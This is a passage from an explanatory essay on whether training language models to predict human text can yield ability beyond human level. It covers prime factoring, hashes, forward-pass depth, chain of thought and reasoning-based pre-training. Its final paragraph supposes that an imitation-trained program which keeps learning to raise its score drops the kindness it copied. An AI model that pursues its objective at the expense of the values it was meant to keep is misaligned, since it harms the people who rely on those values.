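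Sutton goes further in *Richard Sutton*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He says that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and that they will not change when events surprise them. Patel objects that next-token prediction consists of predicting and then adjusting to surprise. Sutton replies that the next token is the model's own action, not the world's response to it. His reply describes a chatbot in use better than a network in training, because much of the training text consists of reports and other people's replies, and the network does adjust when it predicts them wrongly. But Sutton is right that during this training the network never acts and then learns from the consequences.

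Silver and Sutton argue that human feedback also limits what a system can learn. If people judge its actions before seeing the results, the system can't discover strategies that they fail to appreciate. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, illustrates this with move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The experts commenting on the game were sure the move was a mistake, but it later proved to be a key to winning. If such experts had been rating the program's moves, they might have trained it not to play this one.

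A model trained to predict expert moves would also have given move 37 a low probability, and correctly, since few experts would have played it. Its predictions would have been the same whether or not some part of the network recognized the move as strong. A limit on an imitator's performance is therefore compatible with superhuman ability inside it. Silver and Sutton's position is mainly about performance, so it does not directly contradict Yudkowsky's, which is about the thinking that good prediction would take.

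Two commenters on the essay disagreed about whether a clever prompt could draw out superhuman ability. titotal imagined an advanced GPT trained on every chess game between humans and none played by computers. It would need a brilliant understanding of chess to predict the moves of Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion, but titotal argued that it would learn to play like a human and would lose badly to the chess engine Stockfish. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If the game records name the winner first, a user can state that White wins and have the model predict the moves. He thought a good enough predictor could then play at a superhuman level.

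Suppose that White, in a certain position, plays a strong move half the time and a weaker one otherwise, and wins 60 percent of games after the strong move and 40 percent after the weaker one. The strong move was then played in 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 60 percent, of the games White won, so telling a model that White won raises the move's probability from 50 to 60 percent. Such gains can add up over many moves, but they come from reweighting moves that people already make, and White also wins some games because Black blunders. Knowing the result should therefore improve the model's play, but it is far from obvious that it would make the model as strong as Stockfish. titotal gave a similar answer, that the model would still be matching patterns in human games.

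Silver has since acted on his view by leaving Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, describes the company as valued at $5 billion. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, some researchers at DeepMind and many at Anthropic and OpenAI disagree with him and still expect much more progress from language models. Part of this dispute is about which training to add to prediction. Silver and Sutton's claim concerns imitation alone, so a system that passes human level after reinforcement learning doesn't refute it.

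### The facts on which the sides differ

A predictor would gain little from being smarter than people if most of its remaining error is noise or depends on things that left no trace in the record. If the error instead comes from events and reasoning that a better mind could reconstruct, the incentive Yudkowsky describes continues well past human level. Measuring how far present systems have improved under that incentive requires comparing them with people at the same prediction task, not at writing or conversation.

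The answer to Christiano's question depends on how much a network can work out within a forward pass and how much it gains from writing the steps down. Games are the easiest place to test the claim that human data caps a model's ability, because researchers can measure both how well an imitator predicts its demonstrators and how well it plays against them.

None of these positions rules out a planner inside the model. People plan, and if reproducing what they do is the way to predict them that takes the fewest resources, a network of limited size may reproduce some of their planning too. The training task and the loss aren't enough to determine whether it does, or whether the result searches further ahead than the people it was trained to predict.

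## Text that is easy to write and hard to predict

Yudkowsky's list of products and their prime factors is the clearest case of a text that takes far more ability to predict than to write. This is because some calculations, including ones used in cryptography, are quick to do but, as far as anyone knows, impossibly slow to reverse.

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition. Computing f(x) from x takes polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of x. If someone draws x at random and reveals only f(x), every polynomial-time algorithm has a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it, and this chance shrinks faster than one over any power of the length. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but modern cryptography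 depends on the assumption that they do. Multiplying two large primes is the best-known candidate.

### Products and their factors

Suppose a writer picks the primes 89 and 97, multiplies them and writes "8633 = 89 × 97". A predictor that reads from left to right gets 8633 first and has to give probabilities for the factors. It could divide 8633 by each prime in turn, starting with 2, and would find 89 on the 24th try. This is more work than one multiplication, but a patient person could do it on paper. The predictor would then have zero loss on the factors. If it instead ignored the product and spread its probability evenly over the 21 two-digit primes, it would lose log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits, on the first factor.

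If each prime has 1,000 bits, or about 301 decimal digits, a computer can still find two such primes and multiply them almost instantly. Trying possible divisors of the product one by one would take far longer than the age of the universe. Better methods exist, but no published method could factor such a product in a practical amount of time on an ordinary computer.

There are about 2^989.6 primes of exactly 1,000 bits. Choosing two and writing the smaller first therefore has an entropy of 2 × 989.6 − 1, or about 1,978 bits. This is the entropy floor for the whole line in either order, because the primes determine the rest of the line. The table gives the average loss in bits, treating each number as a single item.

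| Order | Item | Predictor that can factor | Predictor that can't factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product first | Product | 1,978 | at least 1,978 |
| | Smaller prime | 0 | about 988 |
| | Larger prime | 0 | 0 |
| Primes first | Smaller prime | 989 | 989 |
| | Larger prime | 989 | 989 |
| | Product | 0 | 0 |

When the product comes first, the predictor that can't factor loses about 988 bits more than the other predictor on the smaller prime. It can then easily find the larger prime by division. When the primes come first, the two predictors do equally well, since both only have to multiply. The line contains the same numbers either way, so the extra loss comes entirely from their order.

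Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, turn this example into a proof. Their documents have the form "The prime factors of m are p₁ × p₂." They assume that, once the primes are long enough, no polynomial-time algorithm can factor the product of two random ones more than 1 percent of the time. A program that composes the whole document before printing it can match the distribution of such documents exactly, by picking two primes and multiplying them. But if a model produces the document token by token, then beyond some length the statistical distance between its documents and the real ones is at least 0.99, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. If the distance were smaller, anyone could factor m more often than the assumption allows by typing "The prime factors of m are" and letting the model continue.

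The proof applies to writing as well as predicting. An imitator that samples from left to right produces a 600-digit number first and then has to find its factors, which it did not choose beforehand. A footnote in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) makes the more general point that predicting the next token and generating a document are equivalent only if computational limits are ignored. The imitator could avoid the problem by writing two primes on a scratch page before it started the line.

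### Why a limited predictor spreads its probability

A predictor that can't factor does best by giving every plausible prime roughly equal probability. If it instead put half its probability on one guess and spread the other half over the rest, it would lose one more bit on almost every line and gain nearly 988 bits about once in 2^988 lines.

An imitator that samples from evenly spread probabilities produces a number that looks like a prime factor but almost certainly isn't one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a similar example with encrypted messages. A model that can't break the cipher can easily stay calibrated (its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true) by treating all possible messages as equally likely. But when someone asks it to decrypt a message, it will give wrong answers. These errors come from a lack of computing power, and more training examples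 wouldn't remove them.

Yudkowsky's other example is a list of hashes, each followed by its plaintext. A hash function turns a text of any length (the plaintext) into a short, random-looking string of fixed length (the hash). Computing a hash is fast, but cryptographers design the functions so that the only way to find a matching text is to try candidates. Suppose each plaintext is 20 random lowercase letters, which carry 94 bits, and each hash has 256 bits. A predictor that can't reverse the function loses 256 bits on the hash and another 94 on the letters, for a total of 350. The entropy floor is 94, because the letters determine the hash. If the letters came first, a predictor able to calculate the hash would reach this floor.

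Yudkowsky contrasts this with training a generative adversarial network, whose generator only has to fool a discriminator. Even if the discriminator had learned to calculate hashes, the generator could make up some letters, hash them, and print the letters and the hash in either order.

Both examples support the no-ceiling claim. A short program can write the list of primes, while a perfect predictor of the list could break codes that protect real messages. But the examples don't show that training would ever find a way to factor, or that such lines make up enough of the total loss to matter. A network that treats these lines as noise, like a player who ignores the message in Christiano's encrypted rock-paper-scissors, may predict the rest of its data almost as well.

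### Whether training finds the way back

Long before language models, computer scientists reached a discouraging answer for the hardest cases. Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, treat an eavesdropper as a learning algorithm. Alice publishes a program that anyone can use to encrypt messages to her, and keeps a secret, the trapdoor, that lets her decrypt them quickly. Eve, the eavesdropper, can use Alice's program to encrypt any messages she chooses. This gives her as many pairs of encrypted and original messages as she likes, and each pair is an example of decryption. If an efficient algorithm could learn decryption from examples, Eve could use it to read Alice's mail.

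The method Eve is looking for is simple, since decryption is a small calculation with Alice's secret. Kearns and Valiant conclude that some simple functions can't be learned efficiently from examples if problems such as factoring and breaking RSA are hard. This holds even for a learner that only has to do slightly better than guessing. The functions include constant-depth threshold circuits, which they describe as a simplified form of neural network. Angluin and Kharitonov, in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, extend the result to learners that can experiment by asking for the answer on any input they choose.

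If the training data contained a million messages encrypted with one RSA key, each followed by the original, a network that stored the private key would predict every original perfectly. Training would favor such a network, and its parameters would have ample room for a key of a few thousand bits. But no efficient method would be likely to find the key unless it also appeared in the data. So a network won't necessarily learn an ability, even if training rewards it and the network has enough capacity.

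The main theorem of Cao and Vempala leaves open whether training can produce a model that factors efficiently. It concerns recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads a text one step at a time and carries a memory forward. If a developer minimizes next-token loss over networks of suitable size, then with high probability no checker of limited size can reliably tell the resulting model's next *k* tokens from real text. A checker can test a factorization by multiplying, so for large enough *k* the model would have to get the factors right. But the theorem's bound on the model's running time grows faster than exponentially with *k*, which leaves plenty of time for factoring by brute force. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the minimum, which Kearns and Valiant give reason to doubt.

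Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, tested the prime example on a real network. They trained two copies of GPT-2 Medium (about 400 million parameters) on 100 million lines, each containing two primes below 100,000 and their product. The product's digits were in reverse order to make multiplication easier to learn. One copy read the lines forward, starting with the primes, and the other read them backward, starting with the product. The losses below are averages per line, converted to bits.

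| Item | Floor, primes first | Network, primes first | Floor, product first | Network, product first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller prime | 13.0 | 13.0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Larger prime | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.1 |
| Product | 0 | 6.6 | 25.5 | 31.1 |
| Total | 25.5 | 32.0 | 25.5 | 43.3 |

The backward network got less than one bit of information about the larger prime from the product. Given that prime, it predicted the smaller one almost perfectly, so it had learned to divide. Its loss on the product itself was also 5.6 bits higher than necessary, because it couldn't distinguish products of two primes from other numbers and wasted probability on the others.

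Numbers of this size are small by cryptographic standards. A laptop can instantly factor any of the products by dividing it by each of the 9,592 primes below 100,000. There are only about 46 million possible pairs, so the average pair appeared about twice in the data. The network still failed to factor, and it was far from perfect even at multiplication. Larger networks would probably do better, but this one fell far short of what the loss rewarded on both tasks.

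Finzi and colleagues did get a network to learn an inversion, on a smaller problem. They used a cellular automaton, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbors. Their rule, rule 30, produces patterns that look random, and researchers believe it is hard to reverse. The team ran it for four steps on random rows of 32 cells, then hid some of the starting cells and trained a language model to predict the final row from the ones left visible.

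With *h* hidden cells there are 2^*h* equally likely starting rows, so the lowest achievable loss is *h* bits, which the network eventually reached. The computation required grew exponentially with *h*, which is consistent with the network trying every setting of the hidden cells and dropping those that conflict with the part of the final row already seen. The program that made the data only applies the rule and deletes some cells, so prediction training produced a method that the generator never used. But that exponential growth also explains why the result doesn't extend to 1,000-bit primes.

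### Structure, noise and what looks like noise

For a predictor with unlimited computation, order makes no difference. The uncertainty about x plus the uncertainty about y given x always equals the uncertainty about y plus that about x given y. Finzi and colleagues prove that this fails for predictors restricted to polynomial time. Let X be a random string of *n* bits and Y = f(X), where f is a one-way function that pairs each string with exactly one other. Write H_Poly for the average loss of the best polynomial-time predictor, chosen as described below. Then

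$$H_{\text{Poly}}(Y) + H_{\text{Poly}}(X \mid Y) \;>\; H_{\text{Poly}}(X) + H_{\text{Poly}}(Y \mid X) + \omega(\log n)$$

The last term grows faster than the logarithm of *n*. The proof guarantees a much smaller gap than the 988 bits of the prime example, but it assumes only that f is one-way.

The choice of the best predictor leads to their central idea. Among the programs P that can run in the time allowed, they pick the one that minimizes

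$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is its average loss on the data. That loss is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that looks random to this predictor. The length of the program is what they call epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a predictor with limited computation can extract.

The predicting program can be longer than the one that generated the data. In one experiment, each sequence came from a random table giving the probability that each of eight symbols would follow each of the others. The network could see only part of the table, so it estimated the missing probabilities by counting what had followed each symbol so far. The generator only had to read from the table. Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no fixed limit on how much longer the best predictor can be than the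 generator, though they haven't proved this. They use the argument to challenge the belief that models trained on human data can't surpass human intelligence.

A longer program isn't necessarily a more intelligent one, and Finzi and colleagues also show that a network can't learn anything from some data that is hard to predict. They trained networks to predict the result of 48 steps of three different automaton rules. Rule 15 produces repeating patterns, which the network learned quickly, and then it had nothing more to learn. Under rule 30 it made no progress at all. Rule 54 mixes regular moving shapes with complicated collisions. Its loss kept falling as the computation grew, and the network learned much more structure than under the other two rules. Hashes and encryption keys are like rule 30 in this respect. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator,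 a program that stretches a short random seed into a long random-looking string, has almost the highest possible time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

The example of the primes is therefore a poor model of how prediction could make a network smarter. For that, a text has to be hard enough to need more than surface statistics and easy enough that partial progress improves prediction. Chess records meet both conditions. Finzi and colleagues trained one network on games written in the usual order, with the moves before the final position, and another on the same games with the final position first. The second task was harder because the network had to work out which moves could have led to that position. The second network had a higher loss but also extracted more structure, except at small amounts of computation, where both learned only simple statistics. After further training on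 new tasks, the two did about equally well on chess puzzles, but the second was clearly better at judging which side had the better position. This supports Yudkowsky's broader intuition more than the primes do, because the harder prediction task gave the network a more useful understanding of chess.

More computation can also make a predictor simpler. In another experiment with rule 54, a network that had to jump straight to the final row learned more about the moving shapes as its computing budget grew. A version that could write out the intermediate rows did worse at small budgets. Above a certain budget it suddenly did better, probably because it had found the short rule itself and could apply it step by step. The first network couldn't follow the generator's steps, so it needed more elaborate knowledge.

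This work also makes it harder to judge how much a real model has left to learn. By definition, no efficient test can distinguish a long pseudorandom string from a truly random one, although a short seed determines every symbol in it. A flat loss curve could therefore mean that the model has reached the lowest possible loss, or that the text still contains a great deal of structure the model hasn't found.

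### How much ordinary text is like this

Ordinary text can be easy to write and hard to predict because people often compose it in a different order from the one in which others read it. Finzi and colleagues quote Sutskever's example of a murder mystery. To predict the name in the final chapter, a model has to work out who did it, whereas the novelist may have chosen the murderer first and invented the clues afterward. A teacher who wants an integral for an exam can write down a function, differentiate it by routine rules and set the result as the problem. Crossword setters also start from the answer. A mathematician whose proof begins "let δ = ε/7" usually found the 7 after working through the rest of the argument.

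In all of these examples, the gap between writing the text and predicting it is much smaller than in factoring. A reader can make partial progress by ruling out four of six suspects, and an exam problem has to be one that students can solve. The hard parts are also a small share of the surrounding text. Guessing evenly among six suspects gives a loss of about 2.6 bits. At Shannon's lowest estimate for English, 0.6 bits per letter, a novel of 500,000 letters contains 300,000 bits, so naming the murderer with certainty would reduce the loss by less than one part in 100,000. A model that had solved the crime would also predict the alibis and evasions a little better, but most of the loss would still come from the novelist's choice of words.

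A whole proof differs from these puzzles because its author, like the predictor, usually had to search for it. Predicting it then takes ability similar to the author's, though not necessarily greater, and the predictor has less time to use it.

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, think that hard cases are common in language. They construct texts for which a program can quickly score a complete string, but the probability of the next symbol is hard even to approximate. For example, a text could give a logical formula and then values that make it true. The values are easy to check, but predicting them requires solving the formula. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no amount of training enables a model to approximate these probabilities unless its size grows faster than any power of the text's length. They say ordinary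 language includes problems of this type, such as logical inference and putting a given meaning into words.

Their proof concerns the worst cases as length increases, and a problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy in nearly every instance people write. The proof also doesn't show that the text is easy to write, since whoever supplies the values may have had to solve the formula first. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) cites findings that some tokens in general text are hard to learn from left to right. This suggests that the problem isn't confined to artificial examples, but the paper doesn't give the share of tokens affected.

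Reading ordinary text backward gives an indirect measure. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained networks of the same design on web text in both directions. With large enough networks, predicting the previous token was harder than predicting the next one in every language they tested. GPT-2 Medium's loss was 0.76 percent higher backward in English and 2.65 percent higher in French. The gap grew with network size and context length, and in English the smallest network did slightly better backward. Shannon had noticed something similar in 1951, when people found guessing backward much harder but scored only a little worse.

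The researchers suggest that this gap arises because people pass on a language by teaching each other changes that are simple in the forward direction, and the reverse of a simple change tends to be less simple. They don't attribute the gap to anything like factoring. In a test on artificial languages, the forward network adapted slightly better to such changes.

A gap of around 1 percent suggests that computational asymmetry plays a small part in the loss on ordinary text, at least for networks of that size. But the gap is a net figure, because texts that are harder to predict forward, such as a mystery novel that names the murderer at the end, partly cancel out texts that are harder to predict backward. A passage that is too hard for the network in both directions wouldn't affect the gap at all. Nobody seems to have directly measured how much human writing has its solutions after its problems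 and was easier to compose than to solve.

Code followed by its output raises a different difficulty. The person who posted it ran the program and pasted in what it printed. Running the program forward gives the answer, so a model predicting the output doesn't have to reverse anything, but it may have to do in a few forward passes what took the computer millions of steps.

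## Predicting hours of human thought in a single forward pass

People also do long computations before they write, and usually leave most of the work off the page. Yudkowsky gives the example of a rap battle that takes someone an hour to write, while a model is trained to predict each word of it on the fly. He says GPT-4 has "200 serial steps or however many layers it's got" to do this, where 200 is a guess.

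If the words depend on an hour of thought, a predictor with few steps can either find a shortcut to the same result or spread its probability over several continuations and accept a higher loss. Yudkowsky's example matters because a shortcut might take more insight than the writer needed, but the example shows only that training rewards shortcuts. Whether networks find them depends on what they can compute in one pass, and they need shortcuts less when more of the writer's thinking is already on the page.

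### Why a longer text doesn't make a pass deeper

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers for every token so far. The network calculates a token's numbers in one layer from the numbers for that token and earlier ones in the layer below. It can work on all the tokens in parallel, but it must finish one layer before it can calculate the next. A network with 100 layers therefore does 100 layers of work in sequence, whether the text has ten tokens or 100,000. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) treats the network as a circuit that gets wider but not deeper as the text grows.

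Each token gets its own pass, so a 1,000-word essay takes more than 1,000 passes. Later passes can use internal results from earlier ones, so a model can prepare for a word well before it comes, as when it plans a rhyme. But because each layer reads only from the layer below, no sequence of dependent steps inside the network can be longer than the number of layers.

Information can get from a model's top layer back to its bottom layer only through a token. When a model writes, it chooses a token at the top, and the next pass reads this token at the bottom and can build on it. A chain of thought uses this route to carry intermediate results from pass to pass. When a model predicts someone else's text, however, the next pass reads the token that the writer chose, so the model can't use tokens to carry its own intermediate results forward.

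### What theory says about one pass

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) work out how much these notes add. Without them, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by fixed-depth circuits whose gates can take a majority vote among any number of inputs, and whose number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. This small class includes multiplying two long numbers, although the GPT-2 networks trained on products of primes show that a network may not learn to do this well.

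TC⁰ probably excludes many problems in which each step depends on the one before, though the proofs rely on standard, unproven conjectures. One example is deciding whether a driver can get from one place to another on a map of one-way streets. Another is simulating any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. The table shows how these limits change with the number of intermediate tokens the model may write for an input of *n* tokens.

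| Intermediate tokens | Effect |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Slightly more at best, with no known concrete problem where they help |
| About *n* | Enough to simulate any finite-state machine |
| About *n*² | Enough to solve the one-way street problem |
| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The positive results come from a construction in which a transformer simulates one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with each token it writes. It can therefore do in *t* tokens whatever the machine does in *t* steps. The construction needs a slightly unusual transformer, and it shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training would find them.

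The negative results are also of limited use for judging real essays, because they concern a fixed network whose inputs grow without limit. For any given input length, a deep enough network could solve the problem in one pass. The theory therefore supports the general point that some long reasoning doesn't fit into one pass, but we can't use it to calculate how many minutes or hours of human thought a 100-layer network can replace.

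### How far networks get without writing

He and colleagues measured the limit on a puzzle like a shell game. The puzzle starts with five cups in a row and a list of rearrangements to carry out in order, and the answer is the final order of the cups. The hardest version uses the 60 rearrangements that consist of an even number of swaps, so a guess is right 1.67 percent of the time. For a long enough list, theory predicts that a circuit of fixed depth can do no better than guess.

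The researchers trained small transformers from scratch. Those that wrote down the current order after every rearrangement solved lists of every length tested, up to 128. Replacing these notes with filler, random tokens or a fixed template cut accuracy to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent. The other transformers had to answer without notes, although their training supplied the correct order at every point in the list. The table shows how far they could follow the list.

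| Layers | Rearrangements followed in one pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 |
| 4 | About 30 |
| 8 | About 110 |

This limit is real, but it is much higher than one rearrangement per layer, probably because a network can combine rearrangements in parallel, merging neighbors in one layer and the merged groups in the next. A person would go through the list in order, taking over 100 steps. The network needs only eight layers because it uses the kind of shortcut that Yudkowsky's argument requires.

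But training gave these networks every intermediate result, which ordinary text doesn't. In a related experiment, the researchers trained networks to write down only some of the intermediate orders, so that each written step had to cover several rearrangements. Networks did no better than guessing unless they wrote every order. A lack of layers can't fully explain this failure, since four layers were enough to follow about 30 rearrangements when training supplied every intermediate result. People often skip steps when they write, and the results of those steps don't appear in the data. A network may therefore have enough layers for a shortcut and still never learn it.

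He and colleagues also gave a text version of the puzzle to Qwen3 language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. This version replaced the cups with a rotating object, and the prompt listed the orientation each rotation produces from every starting orientation. Solving it takes a series of lookups, each depending on the last. When it wrote out its reasoning, the largest model was right 62 percent of the time after four rotations and 29 percent after eight. Without written reasoning, no model was right more than 3 percent of the time, even after four rotations.

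The models seem to have done badly because they lacked training on the puzzle, though the researchers present the result as confirmation of their theory. The models did just as badly on versions that a fixed-depth circuit can solve at any length, and four rotations are far fewer than the 110 that a trained eight-layer network could follow. The result is little evidence about the limits of a single forward pass, but it shows that large models can fail at short chains of lookups they haven't trained on.

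The same team's tests on mathematics allow a rough comparison with human time. The AIME gives strong American high school students three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. The researchers let models reason in writing, then replaced the reasoning with filler and forced an immediate answer. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 percentage points on the 2024 problems and by 69 on the 2025 ones. With its reasoning left empty, it solved none. On MATH-500, which consists of mostly easier competition problems, four models lost 52 to 60 points but still solved 13 to 33 percent, with the largest model doing best.

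So in a single pass, these models could not solve problems that take a good student around ten minutes, but they solved a fair share of easier ones. These figures are better treated as a minimum for what a pass can do, because the models had trained to reason in writing, and a network trained to answer directly might do better. Leading models in 2026 are also much more capable, and among the models tested, the largest solved the most MATH-500 problems without reasoning.

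The filler was as long as the reasoning it replaced, but it did not help. This suggests that what the models had written mattered, and not just the extra passes. Christiano's comparison between direct forecasts and an analyst's notes requires this control. But he was asking mainly about copying human steps, and these models had further training that changed how they reason.

### What the finished text gives away

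A predictor can't write its own notes, but it can use the writer's. Suppose someone works through 200 cup rearrangements on paper and publishes only the list and the final order. The list determines the answer, so the entropy floor for the answer is zero. But a predictor that can't follow the list has to spread its probability over 60 possible orders, so its loss is log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits. If the writer instead publishes the order after every rearrangement, the predictor only has to work out one rearrangement at a time. A fairly simple network can then predict all 200 orders with no loss.

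Textbook derivations, court judgments and many forum answers are closer to the second case. The writer may have taken days, but much of the serial work is written out in the text, so each forward pass has to add only a little. This considerably weakens the comparison between hours of thought and a few hundred layers.

But the help has to include the right steps. He et al. cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning on the 2024 AIME problems after a quarter, half or three quarters of its length and asked the model for the answer. It got 13, 33 and 60 percent of the problems right, respectively. The remaining reasoning already contained the correct answer on 16, 38 and 68 percent. Reasoning that had not yet reached the answer seems to have helped little when the model had to answer at once. A human text that presents a result without the decisive step may be just as hard to predict.

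The writer's hours of thought are also spread unevenly over the words. A historian may take a week to decide that a war began over grain prices, then state this in the first sentence of an article. A model has to predict that sentence without the week of thought. After that, it can use the stated conclusion to predict the remaining paragraphs, so they are easier to predict than they were to plan. Matching the writer's long deliberation therefore lowers the loss on only a small share of the tokens, and a low average loss on essays is weak evidence that a network compresses days of thought into a single forward pass.

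### Letting a model think before it predicts

Developers can remove the constraint by letting a model write its own thoughts before it predicts what a person wrote. The number of serial steps then depends on how long those thoughts are. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) treat published text as a compressed record of a longer thought process and try to recover what the writer left out.

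The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, passages of mathematical web text along with what came next, and had it write out the missing background and reasoning between them. They then trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the text with these thoughts inserted. TinyLlama solved 25.4 percent of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, compared with 5.7 percent after training on the original text repeated many times and 11.2 percent when new text replaced the repetition. Some of the gain probably comes from GPT-4o-mini's own ability, since TinyLlama scored 19.4 percent after training on documents that GPT-4o-mini had simply rewritten to include more reasoning, without separating thoughts from text.

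To reduce this dependence, Ruan and colleagues had a model produce its own thoughts after a short start on GPT-4o-mini's. For each passage X, the model reads the passage and proposes four thoughts that might have led to it. The procedure then picks one at random, with odds proportional to the weight

$$w(Z) \;=\; \frac{p(Z, X)}{q(Z \mid X)} \;=\; p(X \mid Z)\,\frac{p(Z)}{q(Z \mid X)}$$

Here Z is the thought, *p* is the probability the model assigns in the normal order, with the thought before the passage, and *q* is the probability of proposing the thought after seeing the passage. The weight is high if the thought makes the passage easy to predict and the model could plausibly have generated it beforehand. A thought that copies the coming sentence makes that sentence certain but gets little weight, because the model would almost never have generated it in advance.

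The researchers trained a new model on the chosen thoughts and repeated the process. Predictions of unseen mathematical text improved through four rounds, and scores on the MATH benchmark improved through three. But more training on mathematics tended to make predictions of general web text worse, so the method hasn't been shown to improve prediction of all kinds of text.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured how much reasoning improves next-token accuracy in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*. They started with a 14-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and gave it the beginning of a solution to a competition problem. The model reasoned in writing, then named the next token, and received a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Reinforcement learning made rewarded reasoning more likely. The table gives top-1 accuracy, in percent, on 200 held-out samples.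 The researchers classed tokens as easy, medium or hard by how uncertain the starting model was about them, and left out highly predictable ones.

| Model and method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, direct prediction | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| Starting model, reasoning first | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Trained model, reasoning first | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

The trained model gained 3 to 4 points, enough to match direct prediction by a model with 32 billion parameters. The gain is small for the amount of extra computation, and the model still mispredicted three quarters of the hard tokens. Part of the gain may come from additional training on similar problems, since no model in the comparison received the same training without reasoning. Many of the remaining errors may be due to the writer's free choice of words, which no amount of thought can predict.

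In one example, the trained model reasoned about what would follow the words "we can go over some" in a text about calculating the length of a vector. It considered "examples", "steps" and "methods", and recalled what usually comes next in teaching materials. This reasoning was about how people write and involved hardly any mathematics. The starting model's terrible results when it reasoned first also suggest that skill at solving problems doesn't automatically carry over to predicting someone else's solution.

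Dong and colleagues reward top-1 accuracy, whereas Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use log loss. Their reward for a thought *c* before the token *x* is

$$r(c) \;=\; \log p(x \mid \text{context}, c) \;-\; \log \bar p(x \mid \text{context})$$

where *p̄* comes from a slightly older average of the same network, predicting without a thought. If the thought raises the probability of the actual token from one eighth to one half, the reward is 2 bits. If it lowers the probability, the reward is negative. On average, the reward equals the reduction in log loss that thinking brings.

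After this training, a Qwen3 base model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 36.0 percent on a set of mathematics and science tests, compared with 30.9 percent for one that received ordinary training on the same tokens. The lead shrank to 2.6 points after both models had the same further training in solving problems. Thoughts selected for predicting text therefore also help with answering questions, but the tests don't measure how far the loss on ordinary text fell. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) applies a similar idea to longer stretches of text, with the next segment of a document as the target.

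Training a model to reason before it predicts also gives it more room than an ordinary base model to develop the unfamiliar thinking that Yudkowsky expects, at least until the remaining loss is mostly noise. The model still predicts text written by people, but reinforcement learning keeps whatever thoughts improve the prediction, whether or not a person would have had them.

### Learning over weeks and months

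A researcher who spends a year on a problem takes many reasoning steps and also develops new concepts and habits. Some AI safety researchers argue that imitation can't capture this kind of learning. They think a model with fixed parameters can use its context to reproduce how people work things out over seconds, but not how they come to understand a new field over months.

They illustrate the point with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Before each move, AlphaZero runs its network thousands of times as it searches ahead. Copying the program as it stands at one moment is easy, but copying the way it improves is harder. To copy it at one moment, another network can train on positions labeled with AlphaZero's judgments and learn to give similar judgments in one pass, which compresses much of the search.

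In the proposed test, a developer trains AlphaZero by self-play until it reaches a chess rating of 2500, about the level of a grandmaster, and keeps a record of how it played at every stage. A transformer then trains on the whole record, from beginner to grandmaster. With its parameters fixed, it has to continue the trend to 3500, which is far beyond any human player. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 2500 would score about 0.3 percent of the points against one rated 3500. The critics are confident that the transformer would fail, and think a model trained on human science up to 2025 would also fail to continue the next decades of discovery.

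One reply is that people learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a person must learn too. This is true by definition, but it doesn't establish whether training can produce such an imitation. Merrill and Sabharwal removed one possible obstacle by showing that a transformer that writes enough intermediate tokens can carry out any polynomial-time procedure, including one for learning. But the number of tokens needed could be absurdly large. AlphaZero's training, for example, involved about 50 million rounds, each with thousands of runs of a 30-million-parameter network. Writing out every operation as a token would take more than 10¹⁸ tokens.

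A more practical reply is that a language model could search in writing instead of copying AlphaZero's calculations one by one. It could write down a Go position with an estimate of how good each move is, list the 14 most promising moves and 14 answers to each, and use the results to correct its estimates. These 196 positions would fit into a context of 200,000 tokens. The model could then train on the corrected estimates and start again. Each step is fairly ordinary for a language model, so learning this way is quite plausible. But the proposal updates the model's parameters, and the critics had claimed only that a model whose parameters stay fixed after imitation training would fail.

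Letting an imitator keep learning is a problem for anyone who chose imitation because it seems safe. A program might learn Pac-Man from players who are kind to the ghosts. If it then keeps learning by trying to raise its score, it will soon stop being kind to them, because the new objective doesn't reward kindness.

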